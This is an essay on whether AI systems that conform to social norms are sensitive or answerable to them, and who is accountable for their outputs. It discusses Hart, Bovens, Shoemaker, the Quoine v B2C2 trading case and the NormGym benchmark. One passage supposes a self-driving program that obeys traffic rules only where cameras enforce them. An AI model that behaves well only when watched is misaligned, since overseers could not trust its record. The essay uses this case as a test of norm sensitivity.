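# Accountability for AI systems that follow social norms without being sensitive to them

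## What is it to follow a norm without being sensitive to it?

A driverless car and a human driver who both stop at a red light are doing what the rules of the road require. If the driver runs the light, a police officer can ask her why, and a court can hear her answer and fine her. If the car runs the light, bystanders will say just as readily that something went wrong, but it is much less clear whom they should ask for an answer, or whether the car ever followed the rule in the way the driver did. Other AI systems now in use raise the same doubt, such as chatbots that answer a company's customers, programs that make offers on a seller's behalf, and language models that write up the reasons for a decision.

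Here, a norm is a standard by which conduct in a group counts as correct or incorrect, and members usually uphold it by criticism or sanction. A social practice is a pattern of activity that shared norms hold together, such as driving, contracting or publishing research. An adult who takes part in a practice normally adjusts to its norms and also has to answer for breaking them, so we seldom need to distinguish the two in people, but we do in AI systems. The vocabulary makes this harder. Lechterman (2021) observes in *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* that hardly any two commentators on AI mean the same thing by "accountability", and that they often talk past each other as a result. The car in the example below is invented and kept simple to make the differences clear.

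### Four things the car might be doing

At a minimum, the car is assessable by the norm, meaning that stopping counts as correct and rolling through counts as a breach. We can test for this by imagining the opposite outcome and asking whether the word "wrong" could apply to it. A clock that runs ten minutes slow is wrong, even though it hasn't acted badly, but a piece of chalk that drops to the floor gets nothing right or wrong. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars distinguished rules of action, which specify what someone ought to do and apply only to agents, from rules of criticism, which specify how something ought to be and which a clock can satisfy or fail. A boulder that rolls through the junction on red breaks no traffic rule, but a car that does so breaks one, because people built it and admitted it to the road as a vehicle. Since the car's assessability comes from those people,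 we can't infer anything from it about what goes on inside the car.

Behaviour conforms to a norm when it matches what the norm requires, whatever produces the match. One can test for conformity by comparing a log of the car's stops with the traffic code. The car may have stopped because a programmer wrote in a line about red lights, because its makers trained it on recordings of human drivers, because the vehicle ahead had stopped, or because its battery died just as it reached the light. The log would look the same in every case. In *Fundamental Principles of the Metaphysic of Morals*, Kant wrote that everything in nature "works according to laws", but that only rational beings can act according to their conception of a law, a capacity he called the will. The parallel with traffic is imperfect, since a stone cannot break the law of gravity and a car can run a light. Still, Kant's classic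 distinction separates explanations of a stop in which an idea of the rule plays a part from those in which it does not. His standard is also demanding, since the car would need a will to meet it.

On a less demanding definition, behaviour is norm-sensitive when it depends on what the norm requires and changes because it broke the norm. Logs of ordinary driving cannot show this, because red lights, stopping cars, cameras and fines all occur together, and a test has to separate them. Suppose a city puts up a sign allowing drivers to turn right on red at one junction after a full stop. A driver whose conduct depends on the rule will change what she does there and nowhere else. If someone points out that she stopped beyond the line, she will stop short of it next time, at this junction and at others like it, because she had broken the rule. A machine that reacted to every horn would also change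 its behaviour after complaints, so the test must also check whether breaking the rule caused the change. One way to check is to have impatient drivers honk at the car for stopping correctly. If it starts to roll through instead, its behaviour depended on the honking and not on what the norm required.

The results of these tests depend on what counts as the system. Suppose a car runs a red light and the manufacturer's engineers rewrite the software because that was a breach. The firm and its fleet, taken together, pass the tests, but the car alone does not, because the engineers were the ones who noticed the breach.

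Sellars described a middle case between matching a rule by luck and acting on an idea of it, which he called pattern-governed behaviour. In a 1974 passage reproduced in Auerbach's *Sellars on Following a Rule*, he defines it as behaviour that shows a pattern because tendencies that fit the pattern were "selectively reinforced" and tendencies that did not fit were extinguished. The one who behaves need not intend the pattern. This case matters for AI because developers train many systems in roughly this way, adjusting them so that outputs which score well become more likely. A car trained this way stops at red because there is a norm, not by accident, but it was the trainers who had the norm in mind.

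Unthinking conformity to a norm may still be genuine norm-following. For Sellars, becoming a mature speaker involves grasping rules of action, but much competent speech remains pattern-governed. Much human driving is like that too. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, points out that people often keep to social norms without much thought and may not notice a norm until somebody violates it. A driver who brakes at a red light in the middle of a conversation need not have the traffic code in mind. She counts as sensitive to the norm because of what she would do if the rule changed or a passenger objected. *Rule-governed Practices in the Natural World*, a paper influenced by Sellars and by the philosopher John Haugeland, adds that genuine rule-following has a social side and requires resilience. For the driver, resilience would presumably mean that she still stops at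 the red light when others honk at her.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a traffic light to make a related point. Someone who only records traffic can treat the red light as a sign that cars will probably stop. For drivers who accept the rule, it is a signal to stop, which gives them a reason to brake and a ground for criticising anyone who doesn't. Hart (1961) called these the external and the internal point of view in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*. Software that forecasts what other vehicles will do at a junction could do the observer's job, and might well do it better than a person. But accurate forecasts would not settle whether anything in the car corresponds to the internal point of view.

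Hart uses a robbery to argue that an account of obligation needs the internal point of view. A gunman's victim is obliged to hand over his money, but it would be odd to say that he had an obligation to. Being obliged is mainly a matter of what the victim believed and feared. Some theorists had tried to define obligation without psychology, as the likelihood of suffering harm for disobeying. Hart replied that we can say without contradiction that a man has a duty to report for military service even if he has bribed the police and the court and there is no chance that anyone will punish him. His more basic objection was that breaking a rule justifies a hostile reaction, as well as giving grounds to predict one.

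This suggests also testing the car with the cameras switched off. A program that minimised expected fines would stop wherever there was enforcement and might roll through everywhere else. Its conduct would depend on penalties, as the victim's conduct depends on the gun. Such a car could have a spotless record in a city with enough cameras.

Hart also distinguished the internal point of view from a feeling. A hardened swindler who makes off without paying the rent had an obligation to pay it, though he may have felt no pressure to do so. So even if a car feels nothing, that does not decide whether a norm applies to it. The swindler also shows that a person can be unmoved by a norm and still be the right person to ask about its breach.

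Answerability is being open to a legitimate demand to justify one's conduct, and able to meet it. We can test for it by making the demand and seeing what sort of reply is possible. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, gives the example of asking someone why she is so short. At most this is a request for an explanation, because nobody can sensibly be expected to justify her height. On Smith's account, a demand for justification makes sense only for things that reflect a person's own judgments about what counts in favour of what, though she need not have considered those judgments consciously. Suppose a self-driving car and a human driver each run a red light. An engineer can explain what the car did from its log, which shows that low sun had washed out the camera image. The human driver can offer a justification, that she pulled forward to let an ambulance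 through, and her critic can accept or dispute it. A car with a voice could say the same thing, but having a voice is not enough to show that it would be justifying anything, or taking on commitments in the philosopher Robert Brandom's sense.

An agent can be sensitive to a norm without being answerable, or answerable without being sensitive. The swindler is answerable but indifferent to the norm. A guide dog adjusts when corrected at the kerb, yet nobody asks it for its reasons, because it cannot articulate what it did or why. (As in the honking problem, the dog may be responding to the rule or only to its handler's displeasure.) So passing every test of sensitivity would not by itself make a car answerable.

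### Accountability needs a second party

Unlike answerability, which belongs to one party, accountability is a relation between two. The standard definition comes from the study of public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens found the word too vague to establish whether European institutions were accountable, so he narrowed it to a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct. The forum, which may be a court, parliament, audit office or journalist, can question the actor and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

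Scholars dispute the last element, and some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of sanctions, since without it an actor merely supplies information and commits itself to nothing. He prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries have no formal power to punish but can still be very effective in securing redress. Openness alone does not meet the definition. A car maker that published all its driving data would be transparent, but it would not be accountable in this sense unless a particular body could question it and act on the answers.

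"Accountability" is also used more loosely for a praiseworthy quality of officials or organisations. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this virtue from the institutional mechanism in which a forum can hold an actor to account. The mechanism is what matters for the car, but people who call for "more accountable AI" often mean the virtue. A firm might show plenty of this virtue even if no forum could hold it to account.

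Johnson, an ethicist of technology at the University of Virginia, adapts Bovens's definition of accountability to algorithms. She worries mainly that it describes arrangements that already work, where actor and forum agree that the actor owes an explanation. In Volkswagen's emissions fraud, for example, regulators, customers and the company itself all accepted that the company had to explain. But a manufacturer may refuse to tell local residents what it releases into their water because no law requires it to. If accountability existed only where both sides believed in it, actors could escape it by not believing they owed an explanation. Johnson therefore treats accountability as a social practice that can be more or less developed. Its purpose is to constrain power, and people partly create it by practising it. When residents demand an explanation and the firm replies, even evasively, the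 exchange strengthens the belief that the firm owed them one. She concludes that the practice is still developing for algorithms, and that it most lacks norms for how people design and use them.

Johnson argues only briefly that the algorithm itself could not be the actor, because algorithms cannot have beliefs or obligations, explain their behaviour, respond to interrogation or face consequences. Designers and users can do all these things, so they are the ones who should be held to account. However, whether an algorithm can have obligations is close to the point in dispute. The claims about explanation and interrogation describe the systems of a given time, and language models now produce text that at least has the form of explanations and answers. The claim about consequences seems the strongest, but it has also been disputed.

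The resistance comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders. As Lechterman reports their position, present and near-future AI systems cannot be responsible for wrongdoing because, like nonhuman animals, they lack the relevant intentional states, but they can be accountable for it because people can sanction them by modifying or deleting them. Such sanctions meet very little of Bovens's definition. If a city took the car off the road after it ran a light, the car would face a consequence, but it would not have explained anything to anyone or been obliged to. Similarly, a garage does not hold a faulty brake to account by replacing it. One can define accountability so that deletion is enough, but then it no longer involves anyone giving an account.

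Helen Nissenbaum's view, which Lechterman also sets out, is more useful for the car. She holds that a person can be accountable for something without being responsible for it, for instance when a subordinate, a pet or a piece of technology caused it. So it can be legitimate to demand an account from someone who did not do the thing. Who may demand it is a separate question. Lechterman borrows a distinction from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron between agent accountability, which someone owes to whoever delegated a task to them, and forensic accountability, which concerns wrongdoing under general moral and legal standards. A firm that runs driverless cars may account fully to its investors for every journey and still have no account to give a pedestrian hit by one of its cars.

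### One kind of responsibility or several

Moral philosophers use some of the same words differently, to say what it takes for an individual to be responsible. Shoemaker (2011), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, holds that there are three distinct conceptions of responsibility and that a complete theory must explain all of them. Attributability licenses judgements of character, such as calling someone cowardly or generous. Answerability concerns the reasons a person takes to justify her actions. Accountability, in Shoemaker's sense, is liability to sanction for flouting the demands that define a relationship, and the sanction may be as light as an expression of resentment. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins* (2015), the three evaluate character, judgement and regard for others respectively. The division is meant to deal with agents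 at the margins, who may be responsible in one sense but not in another. Shoemaker's test case in the 2011 article is the psychopath.

In Smith's account, Shoemaker gives the example of a mother who cannot stop caring for her son, a serial killer, although she judges him worthless. Her love is attributable to her because it reveals who she is, but she is not answerable for it because it rests on no reasons that she could be asked for. Smith also reports that Shoemaker separates answerability from accountability by comparing a husband who ignores his wife's hints and buys her carnations every anniversary with a husband who has several affairs. The first husband's wife is quietly disappointed, while the second's is furious and swings a golf club.

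Smith rejects the division and defends answerability as the only kind of moral responsibility. She argues that attributability is too broad to be a separate kind. Obsessive-compulsive disorder also explains a person's motives and attitudes, but most people would withdraw the word "coward" on learning that the disorder had kept someone from visiting a friend in hospital. She thinks they would do so because they no longer regard him as answerable. On accountability, she replies that a wife who finally loses her temper over the carnations has changed nothing about her husband or what he did, so her anger cannot have moved him from one kind of responsibility to another. The affairs are a worse failure, which is enough to explain the golf club. Smith admits that the argument over the mother cannot be settled, since neither side can prove whether such love rests on reasons.

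The disagreement affects whether a machine can be partly responsible. People may call the car timid or aggressive, and on Shoemaker's scheme it makes sense to ask whether such words could pick out a thin sort of responsibility in something that cannot give reasons. His conditions would probably exclude the car, because he requires the trait to express what the agent is like as an agent, and a cautious software setting hardly does that. But his scheme leaves room for partial cases, while Smith's does not. On Smith's view, if a system isn't answerable, "aggressive" describes its driving much as "tall" describes a person, and moral criticism does not apply to it. Anyone who wants to say that an AI system is a bit responsible therefore needs Shoemaker's view, or something like it. Shoemaker's "accountability" concerns individual desert, while Bovens's is a relation to a forum, so a company can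 be fully accountable to a court for a car that is not responsible in any of the three senses. In what follows, "accountability" keeps the meaning that Bovens and Johnson give it.

### What is left open

None of this shows that current AI systems lack norm sensitivity. Nor does the fact that they are machines or that someone trained them, since pattern-governed behaviour is common in people too. Each system has to be tested by changing the rule, pointing out breaches, criticising correct conduct and removing enforcement. Some systems may pass some of these tests and fail others. The tests are even easier to run on a chatbot than on a car, because a chatbot can be told a new rule in a sentence.

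Suppose for now that the car lacks sensitivity to the norm and is not answerable either. Its stop at the light still affects others, because the van behind has to brake and a pedestrian may step out. An event has normative significance when it can change what people are obliged, permitted or entitled to do, and we need to work out how far such significance can extend without answerability. If the car runs the light and hits the pedestrian, someone owes her an answer. Who that is will depend partly on moral argument and partly on the law, including what the police can do about a traffic offence when nobody is at the wheel. Unlike this car, some systems give reasons, often fluent ones, whenever a user asks. It remains to be settled whether those reasons change the system's own position in the practice or only make it look more like a participant.

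## How can a system that is not answerable change what people owe one another?

When a traffic light turns red, it changes what the people at the junction owe one another. The drivers facing it have to stop, and the drivers on the cross street may go. The change may be caused only by a timer. The light isn't sensitive to traffic law, or even to traffic, and nobody would ask it to justify turning red.

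A red traffic light creates a duty to stop because drivers, police and courts treat it as a signal to stop, as the traffic code requires. A fallen tree also stops cars, but a driver who finds a way round it breaks no rule. The difference is uptake, which occurs when people treat an output as a move in a practice and duties or entitlements change as a result. The same model of light switched on in a supplier's shop window obliges nobody to stop, because nobody treats it as a signal.

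A red light creates a duty to stop because drivers and officials generally treat it as doing so, even if a particular driver doesn't. A driver looking at her phone may not notice the light, but she still has a duty to stop, and an officer can fine her if she drives on. Officials can also temporarily stop treating the light as binding, as when it sticks on red and a police officer waves the cars through.

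Some events change people's duties regardless of how anyone interprets them. If a child falls into a pond in front of you, you ought to help. A driverless car that hits a pedestrian changes people's duties in the same way, by causing harm. Offers and official decisions, like a red light, bind people only where a practice gives them that effect.

### From fixed signals to composed moves

Lawmakers decided what each of a traffic light's three signals means before anyone installed it. Machines that make contracts have gradually moved away from this practice of fixing the meaning of each output in advance. Two English cases, both discussed in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), show the earlier stages. In 1971 Lord Denning held that the owner of a ticket machine makes an offer by holding it out as ready to receive money, and that the customer accepts by putting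 the money in. In 2007 the High Court considered software that calculated insurance quotes, decided whether a risk was acceptable and generated the policy. It held that the insurer was bound by a policy even while unaware that the policy existed.

The owner of the ticket machine chose the terms, while the insurer chose only the criteria the software used to work out the terms. A company that lets a language model negotiate with its customers chooses even less. It decides to connect the model and gives it a task and some instructions. The model then produces sentences that nobody wrote in advance, and a customer may accept one of them as an offer.

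Uptake works the same way in all these cases, but under contract law it also matters what the parties knew and meant, for example when one of them claims to have made a mistake. If a person wrote the offer, we can ask her. It is less obvious whom to ask when a program produced the offer, and the Singapore judges had to decide this for two programs that had traded with each other overnight.

### Thirteen trades at 250 times the market rate

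Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and kept it liquid by placing standing orders through a program that took prices from other exchanges. Its chief technical officer estimated that Quoine accounted for about 98 per cent of such market-making trades. On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords and, by an oversight, did not update the program to match, so it stopped posting new orders to exchange ether and bitcoin. No alert went out because the alert setting was switched off.

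Over the next six days the remaining orders dwindled. Two customers, the firm Pulsar and Mr Tomita, had been trading with ether borrowed from Quoine. The exchange's software continually checked whether their collateral covered their loans by simulating the cost of closing their positions at the prices then on offer. On 19 April, with very few orders left, the check showed a shortfall, and the software began to buy ether on the customers' behalf at the best price it could find.

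That price came from B2C2, a trading firm whose software also ran with little human attention. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. Its designer, the director Maxime Boonen, realised that the exchange might one day have too few orders for this calculation, so he set a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether. The market rate was about 0.04 bitcoin. Thirteen trades went through at or just below the fallback price, and B2C2 received about 3,092 bitcoin for about 309 ether, which were worth roughly 12 bitcoin at the market rate. According to the dissenting judge, Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account.

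Early the next morning B2C2 sent Quoine a message with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown". Quoine cancelled the trades that day and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued for breach of contract, relying on a clause in the exchange's terms stating that filled orders were irreversible.

The Singapore Court of Appeal held that binding contracts were formed when one program's offer met the other's acceptance, even though no person had known there would be a trade, or on what terms. The parties had chosen a way of trading in which they could not know this, and they had not bargained for a right to review the results. They had in effect agreed in advance that a matched order would count as a contract, whatever its terms.

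### Whose knowledge counts when programs contract?

Quoine's main defence was that its customers had made a mistake. In Singapore, a contract is void if one party was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other actually knew of the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew, but the trades were made by programs, which had no knowledge.

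Quoine suggested that the judges imagine the parties meeting on a trading floor and ask what they would have known and agreed there. The trial judge called this "wholly artificial", because the parties had chosen to trade through programs, and he looked instead at what the programmer had in mind when he wrote the code. The legal scholars Kelvin Low and Eliza Mik, writing on the Oxford Law Blogs (2019), saw a tension in his reasoning, because he refused to personify the software but accepted the substance of an argument that treated it as the firm's agent and the programmer's knowledge as the firm's. They also described a dilemma, which the appeal judges quoted: if only the parties' own knowledge at the time of the trade counts, anyone who trades by algorithm escapes the law of mistake altogether, but if the programmer's knowledge counts, he must have foreseen the future.

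The majority on appeal still looked to the programmer's knowledge, but did not require him to have foreseen the particular mistake. They asked whether, when he wrote the program, he knew or ought to have known that only someone acting under a mistake would ever accept its offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that. They also considered what he, or whoever was running the program, knew between the programming and the moment of the contract. So a trader who learns that the other side's system has broken down, and leaves his own program running in order to profit, cannot rely on having been innocent when he wrote it.

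Boonen passed this test. He first set the fallback at "a very high number", then lowered it to 50 and later to 10. The trial judge accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he had not thought about customers who traded on borrowed currency. The judge called the choice opportunistic but not sinister. The majority added that both programs had done what their designers intended, so the customers were mistaken about how the exchange would operate, not about a term of the contract. Quoine therefore lost the contract claim, but it defeated a separate claim that it had held the bitcoin on trust.

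Jonathan Mance, the dissenting judge, thought that any human would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. *Algorithmic Contracts*, a note from the Singapore Law Review, summarises his test as whether a fundamental error would be obvious to a reasonable person who knew the circumstances, whenever the error occurred. The morning message fits this test well, since people at B2C2 recognised a breakdown as soon as they looked. The majority took the message to show only what Boonen knew once the trades were complete. Their approach gives some advantage to a programmer who doesn't think much about unusual markets, but the advantage is limited because a court can still ask what he ought to have known.

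The majority limited their reasoning to deterministic programs, which they defined as always giving the same output for the same input. They took this to mean that such a program does just what its programmer told it to. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, an article on how the Singapore rules apply to AI, contrasts these programs with non-deterministic systems, whose output can vary for the same input. It describes such a system as having "a mind of its own".

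Determinism seems to be the wrong place to draw the line. A roulette wheel varies its output and has no mind. A trained neural network that runs without any random element always gives the same answer to the same input, although no programmer decided what that answer would be. It made sense to question Boonen because he had typed in the number 10 and could explain why. When a language model negotiates, there may be nobody who can explain why it made a particular offer. The part of the majority's test that carries over best concerns what people learned while the system was running and whether they let it continue.

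### Statutes that name a person

Laws on automated contracts mostly do not require courts to determine what anyone was thinking. Section 14 of the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999 that nearly every state has adopted, provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract between them even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or reviewed the terms. The Act defines an electronic agent as any automated means that someone uses to act or respond without human review, and the official commentary describes it as a tool of the person who uses it. The drafters foresaw programs that would act autonomously as well as automatically, and they expected the courts to adapt the definition if such programs appeared.

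The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting sets out rules for deciding whose act an automated system's output is. The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law adopted it in 2024 as a template for national statutes, so it binds nobody until a country enacts it. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated action to the person who uses the system for that purpose. The other party may not rely on the action if the party using the system could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that it was unexpected.

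Such a rule would have changed the argument in *Quoine*. The customers could hardly have expected the exchange to buy ether for them at 250 times the market rate, so the case would have depended on whether B2C2 should have known this. That question is closer to Mance's than to the majority's, although judges would still have to decide when B2C2 should have known. The rule also suits systems that nobody programmed line by line, because it depends on what people could expect from a system, not on who wrote its output.

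### Four descriptions of the same program

The law can attribute a program's output to a person without deciding what kind of thing the program is. Philosophers and sociologists disagree about what it is, and their descriptions lead to different views of who should be accountable when something goes wrong.

The program can be described most simply as a tool. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* reproduces a passage in which the trial judge in *Quoine* called the programs "mere machines" that do not know why they do anything, and compared them to a kitchen blender that saves a cook from mixing by hand. If that is right, whoever uses the program answers for it. This conclusion is clear and easy to apply, and the US commentary follows the same reasoning. But running a blender does not create a debt, as running a trading program can.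 A company's official seal would be a better comparison, since it also has no mind, yet its imprint can bind the company. This comparison is still imperfect, because a person normally reads a document before stamping it, and nobody read the thirteen trades before the programs made them.

Philip Brey, a philosopher of technology, thinks the tool view has encouraged people to treat artefacts as morally neutral. In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors* (Brey 2014), he also rejects the opposite view, inspired by the sociologist Bruno Latour, that even a speed bump can be a moral agent because it enforces a rule. Engineers intend the bump to slow cars, but the bump has no intentions. We can argue with a person or try to persuade her, but we can only rebuild or remove a speed bump. Brey prefers to call such things moral factors, meaning anything in a network of people and objects that helps to determine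 a moral outcome or someone's conduct. For safe driving, a factor may be intentional, like a speed bump or a traffic controller, or accidental, like a pothole that happens to slow the traffic.

When something goes wrong, Brey would trace what each part of the network contributed and then divide the responsibility among the humans alone. In *Quoine*, they would include the people who overlooked the program when the passwords changed, those who left the alert switched off, and Boonen, who set the fallback price. This is a wider group than the contract claim dealt with. Brey allows that a future system able to deliberate about morality and explain its decisions might deserve to be called a "quasi-moral agent", though it would still lack free will and the capacity to feel blame.

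However, his scheme cannot distinguish a speed bump from a red light. Both are intentional factors that slow cars down. A driver who takes the bump too fast may damage her suspension, but a driver who runs the light has committed an offence. Moral factors explain how a thing contributes to what happens, but we also need uptake to explain how it changes what people owe.

The philosophers John Symons and Syed Abumusab think Brey's standard for agency is too high. In *Social Agency for Artifacts* (2024), they argue that agency comes in kinds and degrees, and they borrow three minimal conditions from work on simple organisms. An agent must be distinguishable from its environment. It must be able to alter its relation to that environment through its own activity, as a gliding bird can and a drifting cloud cannot. And it must regulate its actions by some norm. They argue that chatbots meet these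 conditions in conversation, since a chatbot is a distinct party to the exchange, adjusts its replies and follows rules its developers built in (the chatbot Sparrow had 23).

Following built-in rules shows that a system conforms to norms, but not that it is sensitive to them. Symons and Abumusab use degrees of agency to divide responsibility among people, and do not claim that chatbots deserve praise or blame. If a Tesla on autopilot crashes, they argue, we need to separate the car's decisions from the driver's before we can say how far the driver or the developers are to blame. A driver is not to blame for adjustments that her anti-lock brakes make too quickly for her to notice. A car may also handle an empty highway well but fail to understand what drivers in Lisbon do when an ambulance has to get through a narrow street.

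Symons and Abumusab predict that who is responsible will depend on the system and the setting, and that more of the responsibility may move from the user to the developer as the system decides more. They do not say what happens if nobody qualifies as responsible. Their scale measures agency, which is different from normative significance. A traffic light creates duties even though it has hardly any agency. A very capable chatbot kept in its developers' laboratory could score high on agency and create no duties for anyone outside.

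In *Artificial Communication* (2022), the Italian sociologist Elena Esposito argues that algorithms matter socially because they can take part in communication, not because they might be intelligent. She builds on Niklas Luhmann's theory that communication happens when someone understands an utterance as conveying information. The receiver doesn't need access to the sender's thoughts, so a user can learn something from an algorithm that has none. This explains uptake better than the other descriptions because it shows how an output can count as an answer to a question when nobody meant it as one.

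Esposito's account is less helpful for deciding who is answerable. A customer can understand a chatbot's statement about a refund without knowing whether the airline has to honour it, which a Canadian tribunal had to decide in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). *Quoine* poses a different problem for the account, because no person was there to understand the offers when the programs exchanged them. The exchange's terms had already fixed what the offers would count as, and people interpreted the offers only afterwards, once they were in dispute over the money.

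### Is all the significance borrowed from people?

Someone who holds the tool view may reply that the machines contribute nothing of their own. People wrote the traffic code and the exchange's terms and connected the programs, and a court enforced the result. On this view, the program changes duties only as a pen does when someone signs a contract.

We can test the claim by removing the human contributions one at a time, starting with the practice. If B2C2's program had sent the same figures to a printer in an empty office, nobody would have owed anybody anything. The program's power to bind people therefore comes from the practice, and so far the claim is right.

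Suppose the practice stays the same but nobody decides what the output will be. *Quoine* tests this only partly, because Boonen had chosen the number 10. A company might instead let a language model negotiate with its suppliers, and the model might promise one of them delivery by Thursday, with a discount for each day of delay. Nobody at the company had thought of such a discount. If the supplier accepts, and the law attributes the promise to the company, the company owes delivery by Thursday or the discount. The model's authority came from people, but nobody at the company had decided on this particular obligation.

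The model can change what people owe one another without having any standing of its own in the practice. A lottery machine settles who is entitled to the prize, although nobody chose the winner, and we don't conclude that the machine awarded it. People often agree to be bound by something they don't control, such as a coin toss or next month's interest rate.

The organiser of a lottery can list every possible result before the draw, and a ticket buyer knows roughly what she may win or lose. A company that lets a language model make promises cannot list every possible result, so it is less clear what the company has agreed to. The Singapore Court of Appeal said that the traders were content to abide by what their algorithms did, at least within the "ambit of their programmed parameters". B2C2's program had parameters that a witness could explain in court. For a language model, the ambit would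 have to be based on something else, such as its instructions, the company's limits on its authority, or what a customer could reasonably believe it was allowed to promise.

The claim that all the significance of the system's outputs is borrowed is true of their power to bind people, but misleading about their content. The borrowed power is a good reason not to treat the system as a party. It also supports making the deployer answer, since the deployer chose to lend its authority to a system whose outputs it couldn't list. But the deployer may only be able to explain why it used the system, not why the system made that particular promise.

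### When the norms themselves shift

Social norms may change when machines take part in the practices they govern. Symons and Abumusab discuss a Google assistant that can attend a video meeting in a user's place, deliver her main points and take notes. Each person who sends one saves some time. If everyone does, meetings as people have known them will probably stop, and colleagues might no longer be expected to turn up and listen to one another. Symons and Abumusab raise similar worries about how companion chatbots might affect dating, and how care robots might affect people's sense of responsibility towards elderly relatives. They predict these changes but do not measure them.

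*Quoine* is a small, real example of such a change. Before the case, as far as the judges knew, no court had applied the law of mistake to contracts made by trading algorithms. Now anyone in Singapore who runs such a program has a reason not to leave it running for profit once they learn that the other side's system has failed. The judges made this change, which they described as an incremental adjustment of existing law, because programs had begun to do the trading. It applies even to people who had nothing to do with the thirteen trades.

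Here too, the programs' actions got their significance from people, since judges changed the rule. The difference is that B2C2 and Quoine had authorised their software only to trade, and nobody had authorised it to change the law of mistake. Similarly, users who each authorise an assistant to attend one call would not be authorising an end to the old expectation about meetings.

This makes it harder to say who is accountable. The tool view and the contract statutes trace each output to its user, but no single output ends a custom. Symons and Abumusab insist that damage to social norms can be a harm in its own right, which gives people grounds for complaint, but their degrees of agency do not identify who should answer it. Brey's approach is more helpful because he evaluates whole arrangements and asks how people could redesign them. For the meetings, this would hold accountable those who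 can change the arrangement, such as the company that sells the assistant or an employer who decides whether staff may send one. They would have to justify the arrangement even if every individual use had been harmless.

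## How well do current AI systems pick up the norms around them?

If colleagues stop expecting one another to turn up to meetings, a new employee will probably notice within a few weeks by seeing who stays away and whether anyone remarks on it. An AI system trained before the custom changed will keep applying the old expectation unless it can learn from how the people around it behave.

Gillian Hadfield, who studies law and AI at Johns Hopkins University, thinks developers should aim for this ability. In *Alignment is social* (2025), she argues that static documents such as constitutions are not enough to fit AI systems into human groups, because the shared judgments that hold a group together keep changing. In an essay on the Knight First Amendment Institute's website, she and two co-authors call the missing ability normative competence, which they define as the computational ability to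 detect social sanctions, attribute them to specific behaviours and adjust future actions accordingly.

Attribution is the hard part, and the car that reacts to every horn can't do it. The definition starts from sanctions, so it is slightly weaker than norm sensitivity. A program that only minimised penalties could satisfy it if it correctly worked out what the penalties were for.

### Why researchers test models on pointless rules

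A language model's training text already contains a great deal about familiar norms. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) discusses a cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but keep stray phones. Safety researchers once thought this would be difficult to specify, but Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model already has the information that a wrapper is less likely to belong to anyone. This information helps the robot, but it makes the task a poor test of whether the robot can pick up norms, since the robot would do the right thing even in a house where nobody had ever corrected it. The test wouldn't show whether the robot could pick up that household's own rule about, say, old newspapers.

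Researchers avoid the problem by making up norms that no model could have read about. They call these "silly rules". *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) introduced the term for rules that bring no direct material benefit to anyone else when a person follows them. A dress code is silly in this sense, though the people who follow it may care about it very much. A speed limit is what the paper calls an important rule, because other people are safer when a driver keeps to it.

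The main example comes from ethnographic work on the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and carry far more arrows than they need (on nine foraging trips in one season they carried 402 and used nine). An AI system that learned arrow-making by keeping only the steps that make arrows fly would drop most of these practices. The best evidence that they are norms is how the others treat the one man who makes his arrows differently, very long and with bright feathers. They mock him, and he does not socialise with the rest of the village.

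Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also tried to explain why groups have silly rules. In their simulations, members of a group of 100 stay only as long as they expect enough of the others to punish breaches. Each encounter shows a member whether one more person punishes breaches. The member can lose a lot by finding this out when the rule is important, but little when the rule is silly. Groups with many silly rules that were easy to follow and enforce therefore held together better after a false alarm about enforcement, and broke up faster when enforcement really had collapsed. If following and enforcing the rules was too burdensome, groups with many silly rules collapsed early.

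Silly rules, such as a rule against moving on odd-numbered turns, have no purpose that would help anyone extend them to new situations. These tests therefore measure how well a system can use other people's conduct and reactions to infer what a norm allows, but not whether it understands what the norm is for. That understanding matters in ordinary practices, where, for example, a driver who knows that red lights prevent collisions can work out what to do when the lights fail.

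### Fifty hidden norms in a grid world

*NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the larger of two recent studies, simulates a community. A newcomer enters a place such as a café, drawn as a grid of squares, with five to nine other agents. It has two goals, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. At each step it can move one square or wait. The same norm applies to everyone there, but the newcomer does not know what it is.

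There are 50 norms in four families. Twelve restrict access, for example by closing the left door to everybody. Eleven concern procedure, such as moving only on even-numbered turns. Sixteen coordinate agents by prescribing the shape of a queue, such as a left bend or a zigzag. The other eleven allocate seats, doors and space, for instance by requiring agents in orange shirts to leave by the left door and agents in green by the bottom one.

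An agent can break the norm, but if it does, it loses 20 points and a red cross appears on it for one step, where every agent can see it. A completed goal earns only 10 points, so breaking the norm always leaves the agent worse off.

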